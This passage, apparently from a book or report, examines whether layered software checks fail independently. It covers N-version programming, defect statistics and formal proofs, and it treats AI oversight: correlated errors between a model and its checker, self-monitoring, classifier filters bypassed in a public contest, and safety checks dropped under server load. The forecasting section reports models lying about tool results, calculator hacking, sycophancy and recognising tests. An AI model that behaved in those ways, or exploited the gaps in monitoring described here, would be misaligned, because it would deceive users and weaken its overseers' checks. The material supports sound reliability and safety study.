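However, programs with the same fault sometimes failed on different inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

### The objections to the experiment

The experiment tested a method called N-version programming. Algirdas Avižienis, whose taxonomy of faults came up earlier, was one of the method's leading advocates. He and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years, and Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

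Avižienis blamed a "casual programming process" and argued that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the programs failed on 27% of inputs, though the experimenters may have picked difficult inputs. No one had run a controlled comparison to test whether a stricter process reduces joint failures.

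The critics also had a competing result from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Avižienis and colleagues had produced six programs in six languages and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But this counts faults that look alike, while independence concerns whether programs fail on the same inputs. In the 1986 programs, some joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Testing the UCLA programs after acceptance revealed five more faults, two of which were an identical pair. The numbers are tiny, but they would fit a process in which testing removes individual programmers' slips and leaves shared misunderstandings behind.

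Another complaint was that 200 acceptance tests were too few. But the students had also tested their own programs, and Knight and Leveson cite an eight-program study by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. They suggest that the mistakes programmers easily make are also easy for test writers to make. If so, a test suite and a second program are dependent checks, even though one works before release and the other at runtime.

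Another objection was that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages. The reply was that the extra pages made the programs more alike by telling programmers how to do the job, and the UCLA team had described part of its specification as "overspecified".

The critics' objection to the definition of failure is stronger. The experiment counted a joint failure whenever several programs went wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson say that a system that produces no usable answer has also failed. That is true of an interceptor that has to launch. In Gothenburg, though, the signals turned red whenever the two programs disagreed, so only matching wrong answers were dangerous.

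None of the objections shows that separately written programs fail independently. A NASA study of twenty programs from four universities also rejected that assumption, and one of the critics was on the team. It is less clear how far the result extends. The 1986 programs had at most about a thousand lines, and most of the people who wrote them had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Experience may not help much, since a participant with more than ten years of professional work wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

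The dispute also drew attention away from how well voting had worked. When three of the programs voted, the average failure rate fell from about 700 in a million to about 40 in a million, so the second and third programs were well worth having. But anyone who had multiplied the individual failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently, would have predicted about one in a million, roughly a fortieth of the actual rate.

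### The same specification, given to AI coding agents

Writing many versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the unchanged 1986 specification to 23 language models running in five coding tools, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. Most of the others produced no usable program or crashed.

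Over a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The excess was far larger among programs written in the same language. The Rust programs failed together 419 times, compared with about five expected.

Using a different model or language did surprisingly little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the programs came from different coding tools.

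Most of the overlap comes from one geometric calculation. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger than necessary. Three points that lie almost in a line, with the outer two 2 km apart, fit inside a circle with a radius of about 1 km, while the circle through all three could have a radius of 100 km. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. A few agents did make mistakes because of a real ambiguity about angles, but the circle mistake looks like a simple geometry error, much like the forgotten 180° in 1986.

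They then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But much of the drop is due to one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which two better programs can always outvote. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times, not far above the average with voting. Voting cut failures by a factor of about three for the agents' programs, compared with about seventeen for the students' programs.

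The study covers one specification and one program per combination of tool, model and language, so another run might give different numbers. The models may also share training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible confounder. But a company that plans to have one commercial model check another needs results that include any effect of shared training data.

### Reading the code and running it

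Every program in these experiments did the same job, whereas checks at different stages work in different ways, so they have a better chance of missing different faults. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), Basili and Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in four small programs using three techniques. In code reading, people work out what the code does without running it. In functional testing, they choose inputs from the specification and ignore the code, and in structural testing they choose inputs that execute every statement.

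The professionals found the most faults by reading and the fewest by structural testing. The student results were less clear, with no difference between the techniques in one of the two groups. The kind of fault each technique found matters more for layering. Reading was best at finding interface faults, where parts of a program pass data to each other incorrectly, while functional testing was best at finding control faults, where a program takes the wrong branch.

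Wood, Roper and colleagues compared three techniques, alone and in combination, in *Comparing and Combining Software Defect Detection Techniques* (1997). The three were about equally effective overall, and which one did best depended on the program and its faults. Combinations were consistently much more effective than single techniques.

A second check with the same technique would also provide some of that gain. But in the railway signalling data that Littlewood and colleagues analysed, one round each of reading and testing left fewer faults than two rounds of either. That study and the classroom experiments used small programs, so we can't estimate from them how large the advantage would be for a trained model or a system with millions of lines of code.

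### One model checking another

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, both in tests and at runtime. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models share errors. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a question with four options would match a third of the time.

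Suppose a checker answers each question itself and flags any answer from the first model that differs from its own. If the two models give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the checker would catch only the other 40%. Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. A better checker may therefore miss fewer faults overall while its errors overlap more with the first model's.

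Checkers can also be biased towards models like themselves. Goel and colleagues report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Anthropic has tried what looks like the worst case, a model checking itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little computing power because the model has already processed the conversation.

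In such a check, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It did so even though whatever misled the model while it was answering could have misled it again. Zhang and colleagues also say that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so the methods do not all miss the same cases.

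The overlap between the checks' blind spots is still unknown. The 78% is a share of the conversations another classifier flagged, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both checks missed. Anthropic could estimate the overlap by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, or by planting harmful ones and seeing which checks catch them.

### A filter on top of a safety-trained model

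Researchers can test a runtime filter by attacking a model with and without it and counting the harmful answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They trained two classifiers, one for users' prompts and one for the model's replies, on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The model had already been through safety training, so the experiment measured what a runtime check adds to training done at build time.

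On a set of machine-generated attack prompts, the model gave harmful answers 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% of the time with it. The filter therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's training. The test measured how often both layers failed together, so this result doesn't depend on assuming that they fail independently. The filter also increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

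The 4.4% result holds for those attacks, but people who know about a filter can look for ways around it. In a public contest that Anthropic held in February 2025, four participants got past the filter on all eight levels. The contest is probably the better guide for an operator who expects determined attackers, because the 4.4% better reflects people who reuse known methods.

How often a filter refuses harmless requests matters as much as how often it stops harmful answers, since a filter that blocked everything would let no harmful answer through. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

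*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor system with two stages. A classifier that uses little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything itself. The system is about as robust as a single classifier that examines every exchange, with 5.4 times less computing overhead.

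In this arrangement, the system blocks an exchange only if both stages object to it, so a miss by either one is final. If each stage misses 5% of harmful exchanges, independently of the other, the two together miss 9.75%. If they miss exactly the same ones, the total is only 5%, so overlap is an advantage here. The second stage does reduce false alarms. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the system refuses only 0.2% of harmless exchanges. The effect of adding a layer therefore depends on whether each layer can block an exchange by itself.

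*Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports that classifiers that read the model's text performed better when combined with probes, which are classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

### Checks that a busy server drops

People who test a filter in a laboratory usually assume that it runs every time. SGLang, a team that makes software for running language models on servers, and the AI company Reflection AI tested that assumption under load in late 2026. With 64 people using the system at once, the server's standard memory clean-up dropped 18.38% of the safety checks, according to AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026). When the server protected the memory that the checks needed, it ran for six hours and produced almost 60 million tokens (fragments of words) without missing a check.

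A skipped check is a different fault from a wrong judgment, and training the classifier further won't fix it. Suppose the refund shop's monitor misses 10% of frauds when it runs, and the server skips 18.38% of its checks. If the shop pays out whenever a check is missing, it misses about 26.5% of frauds overall. Several monitors on the same server might well skip checks during the same busy minutes, which would make heavy load a common cause of failure.

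AI in Testing Daily recommends confirming that an application stops safely when a check times out or returns no score. Stopping keeps conversations from going through without that check, but it also creates false alarms. If the shop were that busy all day, it would hold up about 3,700 of its 20,000 conversations, nearly all of them honest.

Load can also affect the refusals that a model learned in training. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch can slightly change the arithmetic behind each answer, sometimes enough to change whether the model refuses a borderline request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* re-examined 55 cases in which a model's answer seemed to have flipped for this reason. On vLLM, a widely used server program, 22 of the flips happened again, but none did in a mode that keeps the arithmetic the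 same for every batch.

Such flips seem to be rare, and across fifteen models they affected safety no more than they affected other abilities. But a tester who sends prompts one at a time would not see them. The paper recommends testing refusals on the exact software and batch settings that will serve users. The shop could combine this with its comparison of the tested and live configurations at deployment.

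## Defect records and proofs from software projects

Companies that log each software defect and the step at which it was found can measure how well a whole series of checks works on real projects. The usual measure is defect-removal efficiency, the share of known defects that developers remove before release. Capers Jones (2021), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, calls it the most important single metric for software quality. A defect here is roughly a fault, though many companies also count errors in documents.

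Suppose the shop's new order system starts with 400 defects. Reviewers find half of them, leaving 200. Static analysis, in which a program searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it, finds 40% of those, leaving 120. Tests find 60% of the rest, so the system goes live with 48 defects. Together, the three steps remove 352 of the 400 defects, or 88%.

The shop can't calculate that figure, because it doesn't know about all 48. If users report 30 of them in the first three months, the shop will divide 352 by 382 and get 92%. If they report only ten, it will get 97% for the same software. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks* describes a common workaround, which is to treat the defects found by the end of all the checks as the total. That makes every check look better than it is.

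Jones puts average defect removal in the US in 2011 at about 85%, and above 99% for the best projects. Design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70% of defects, according to a 1996 article by Jones cited in IfSQ's *Inspection catches 70% of defects*. Jones's range for static analysis is 55% to 90%, and the blog post *Static Analysis Typically Results in 85% Defect Removal Efficiency* (2010) attributes the variation to how well teams use the tools. Jones gives a range of 75% to 99% for three kinds of activity combined, and 95% to 99.99% for four. Jones says that no project gets above 95% by testing alone.

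These figures fit the modest form of the layering claim, but they are weak evidence. Jones gathered much of the data through consulting work, and outsiders cannot examine the projects behind the percentages. The categories are loosely defined, since an "inspection" could be a week with a checklist or an hour of skimming. A figure of 99.99% means one known defect in 10,000 escaped, and few projects have enough known defects to measure that. Companies that pay for four kinds of checking probably also employ more careful programmers, which could explain part of the result.

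Even perfect records would provide little evidence about whether the layers' reductions multiply. A defect that reviewers remove never reaches the tests, so the log cannot show whether the tests would have caught it too. In the example, the tests caught 60% of the defects that two other checks had missed, but they might have caught 75% of the original 400. The railway signalling experiment could measure how much the two groups' findings overlapped only because both groups looked for the same planted faults.

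### Whether late fixes cost more

Managers often justify early checks by saying that a defect costs many times more to fix later. This is plausible because one wrong sentence in the requirements can affect hundreds of lines of code, as well as tests and manuals. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the claim to *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm, or to related work. Boehm's curve for the cost of a fix came from large 1970s systems at companies such as IBM and TRW, and it rose about a hundredfold before delivery. The curve for small projects was flatter.

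Much of the later support was weak. A NASA report listed nine sources as studies of the effect, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used real project data. Four of the others gave fictitious examples. The source for the series 1, 10, 100, 1,000 gave no data.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes, along with the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each removal task by the number of defects it removed. The table gives some of the median times, in minutes per defect.

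| Where the defect arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The time spent per defect rose by a statistically significant amount only for defects from the planning phase, from 8 minutes in requirements review to 24 minutes in unit testing.

The method was, if anything, biased towards finding a rise. If a round of testing takes ten hours however many defects it finds, finding 20 defects works out at half an hour each, and finding two at five hours each. Teams that remove most defects early will therefore seem to spend a lot of time on each late one. Jones also warns in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* that cost per defect is a seriously flawed metric. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge the bias but still found no large effect.

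But the times varied so much that the data can't rule out a twofold or threefold rise. For requirements defects fixed in system testing, the median time was 24 minutes, and the middle half of the times spanned 108 minutes. The study does make a fiftyfold or hundredfold rise very unlikely in projects like these. The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people working for about two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method built around reviews and coaching, which came from the institute that employed two of the researchers. Late defects may have been quick to fix partly because these teams had removed 44% of their defects before coding began.

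The data also stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues argue that older studies showed steep rises even before delivery, so finding no such rise counts against the whole claim. Their argument is less convincing for the period after release, when new kinds of cost appear. At an earlier workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, though they supplied no raw data.

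A defect's consequences also go beyond the time developers spend fixing it. A programmer may need ten minutes to correct a line of code whether it runs on a website or in a pacemaker, but somebody then has to update every pacemaker, and the fault may already have hurt a patient. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The shop runs its agent on a server, so it can change the system prompt in minutes. For systems that are hard to recall, the potential harm and the difficulty of reaching every copy justify early checks, even if later repairs don't take a hundred times as much work.

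### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof shows that the code meets its specification for every input, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*.

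A proof guarantees that the program meets its specification as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Suppose engineers prove that the shop's payment tool never pays a refund larger than the purchase price. A customer who returns an $80 coat could still receive $80 twice, because each payment on its own satisfies the specification. The proof also assumes that the order database has the right price, so an error there could make a refund too large. The proof checker would find neither problem, since the proof contains no mistake.

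A design-time proof leaves another gap because it covers only a model of the system, as with the robot in the nuclear store. Such proofs are good at finding faults in the design. Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several servers consistent, has a formal specification, and Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* credits it with preventing a great many bugs. But Antithesis, which sells software testing, also describes bugs in programs that implement Raft. The specification covers the core of the protocol, and programmers have to work out the rest.

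Engineers can close this gap by proving properties of the code, which makes the proof a build-time check. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes both kinds of proof for the Monad blockchain. A design-level proof caught problems in one feature but could miss faults where the code differed from the proved model. For another feature, a proof about the C++ code exposed undefined behaviour (an operation whose result the language leaves open) that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

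### Testing software that already has a proof

Testers can check how much a proof guarantees by trying to break the software it covers. One of the largest such efforts tested compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a program that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so testers don't need to know the right answer beforehand.

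Three years of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs, uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Compilers crashed on valid programs and also silently produced incorrect code. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof for most of its stages. Csmith found no bugs in its middle stages, though it found them there in every other compiler tested. It did expose wrong-code bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but after the developers had dealt with those, about six years of processor time turned up no more.

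Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion (jifengwu2k, 2022, *Paper Reading*), so the tests revealed little about how any compiler handles these common features. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests overnight on LLVM, a widely used compiler without such a proof, and found no bugs. By then its developers had fixed the ones Csmith could trigger. A clean test record alone therefore doesn't distinguish a proved compiler from one debugged with the same tool. CompCert's proved stages are impressive because the tests found no bugs in them from the start.

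Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers. The bugs were in the specifications, the tools around the proofs, and the "shim layer" (the unproved code that connects a verified program to the operating system and network).

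The MIT course notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain that a specification can require too little, for example by not stating whether the system may carry out a request twice. The shop's two $80 refunds would be a fault of this kind.

None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking there. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) quoted this result in reply to readers who took the study as evidence against proofs. Unverified systems, by contrast, do have known protocol bugs, according to the paper. Derek Jones (2017) objected in the same discussion that this comparison is unfair and asked which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources, a reasonable question that the study doesn't answer.

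A recent case fits the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* recounts how ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct in the proof language Lean. A tester then used Claude to "fuzz" it, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the tester found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs, but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

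Proofs and tests therefore come close to having opposite blind spots. A proof rules out faults in the part of the system it covers, including faults far too rare for tests to find, so testers can concentrate on the specification and that part's connections to everything else.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs take so much work that they have been limited to a few small, critical programs. The seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years to verify, and CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

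The team started from existing fuzz tests, each of which passes if the library doesn't crash on the inputs it happens to receive. For each test, the team wrote a statement that the library doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code).

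Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One of these bugs, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The proofs total about 180 million lines.

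The guarantee covers only a single-threaded program that has a fixed amount of memory and loads no shared code while running. The program is compiled for RISC-V processors, which most laptops and servers don't use. Compiling the same library for an x86 server produces a different file, which these proofs do not cover. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the repaired version.

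Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof for an x86 program. Both projects verify the compiled file, so their proofs don't rely on the compiler, which could have bugs like those Csmith found. But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people must still trust a great deal, including the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux.

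Freedom from crashes is also a limited guarantee, since a compression library could silently return the wrong file without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work but rarely triggers a failure that automated tools detect.

In the Theorem project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The team ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. Because the interpreter matches the description, this agreement is evidence that the description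 is right.

Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. This is true of the proof but not of the specification, because no checker can compare the specification with what people want. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say this is why the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models.

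Tolmach and Klaus give the example of an AI tool that had to formalise the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. In another test, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

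As proofs take less work to produce, effort is likely to shift between the stages. A proof at build time can replace much of the testing that looks for crashes, and redoing it for each new version becomes practical. People then have more reason to spend their time on design, where they decide what to prove, and on testing the proof's assumptions. If one model writes the code, the specification and the proof, all three may contain the same misreading of the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby's bound has a separate term for common causes of this kind.

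### Why most language-model behaviour has no specification

Engineers can prove only what they can state precisely. "The program does not crash" is easy to state. Keles argues that exact definitions are harder to write the closer software is to its users, and that the layers closest to users have no uniform notion of correctness. Much of what a language model does is in those layers. The shop wants its agent to be considerate to a grieving customer and to refuse a fraudster who tells the same story. A full specification would have to define which replies are acceptable for every possible message. The shop trained a model on old tickets because nobody could write such rules down.

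Engineers could still prove some properties of the software around the model. For example, they could prove that the payment tool never refunds more than the purchase price in total and pays each refund at most once, whatever the model outputs. In principle, they could also prove that the server performs exactly the arithmetic specified by the model's weights, but correct arithmetic would not stop an agent from giving in to emotional pleas.

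Defect counts have the same problem. Without a specification, people can disagree about whether one lenient refund is a defect, and a general tendency to give in could count as one defect or thousands. The agent's defect-removal efficiency would depend mostly on how the shop chose to count. A more practical measure is how often the agent behaves in a particular way. The shop can estimate this rate before release and compare it with the rate in live conversations afterwards.

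## Predictions before release compared with behaviour after release

A test result can serve as a forecast. If the shop's new agent grants a bad refund in 2 of 1,000 test conversations, the shop should expect about 40 bad refunds a day once the agent handles 20,000 conversations a day. A few weeks of live use will show whether that figure is right.

Many predictions made before release seem to fail, judging by surveys that the technology news site VentureBeat ran in 2026. In July, VentureBeat (2026) reported that half of 157 enterprises had shipped an agent that passed internal evaluations and then failed a customer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives a figure of 61% for August, counting only respondents whose organisations test before release.

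These percentages are unreliable. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) gives a range of roughly 42% to 52% across VentureBeat's surveys, which leaves out the 61%. In October, 42% of respondents who test before release said their tests had missed failures, and about half of those reached customers. The comparable figure would then be about 21%, a third of August's. Companies are unlikely to have improved so much in two months, so the difference probably comes from who answered and how VentureBeat worded the question. The August respondents were self-selected readers and panel members, and even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The published figures also don't show how many bad features the tests stopped, so readers can't calculate a miss rate from them.

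### Why tests mispredict live behaviour

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why AI companies' tests may poorly predict behaviour after release. One is that testers measure only the misbehaviour they have thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy when its 2025 update to GPT-4o began flattering users.

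Test prompts are also often unlike ordinary use, so a model can do better on them but worse after release. OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues work, keeps a test set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. On the prompts about sexual content, 3.9% of GPT-5.2's replies were unsafe, compared with 6.6% of GPT-5.1's. In live use, the rate of such replies rose from 53 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 89 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2.

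Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

Unrepresentative test data was a problem long before language models were common. Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, offered a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed it on records from three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of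 all stays. About seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

Part of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model also counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect it. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. According to the health news site STAT, Epic revised the model in 2022 to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

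### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, deals with both of Epic's problems by using the developer's own recent traffic and measuring the same thing before and after release. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
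2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the live product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grading procedure for each. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders examine the new model's live replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

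The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The shop could do the same with last month's refund requests. It would have to disconnect the payment tool, or the replay would issue real refunds.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

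The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before any member looked at the outcomes. Both sets were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes. The results for the earlier models are retrospective.

The study is also limited to ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. An agent like the shop's would normally run through the API, so these rates may not apply to it. People who intend to misuse a model may also be more likely to opt out of data sharing.

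### Right about most large changes, but no better than "no change" overall

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Across the three transitions from one model to the next, there were 13 cases in which the live rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 and Challenging Prompts also offered a prediction. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's one miss was the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, which Challenging Prompts also missed.

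Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model scored a perfect 0%, so the test could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

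Forecasting the actual rates proved harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
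| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or about 6.7. Some forecasts were much closer. The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted it to within 5%.

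However, a forecast that takes much less work did about as well. It assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. By the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, the forecast's median error is also a factor of about 1.5.

Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat "no change". They scored each forecast by its average loss,

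loss = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where *p* is the predicted rate, *N* the number of live replies sampled and *K* the number that the grader flagged. The loss is smaller when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the smaller loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly larger. The test gave *p* = 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

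The researchers also registered a second hypothesis, that the simulation would predict more accurately than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. The evidence for this was weak in the forecasts filed before release (*p* = 0.13) and strong in the revised forecasts (*p* = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the second *p*-value to 0.047. They had seen the outcomes by then, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

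OpenAI argues that large changes are the most important ones to predict. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, the simulation's prediction was closer than a forecast of no change in 8. But a developer can't identify those categories until after release, and a forecast of no change will inevitably do badly on categories chosen because they changed.

Before release, the developer has only the forecasts. Eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in five of those the rate moved in the predicted direction. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a fall but the rate rose. A release decision that relied on those three forecasts would have been too optimistic.

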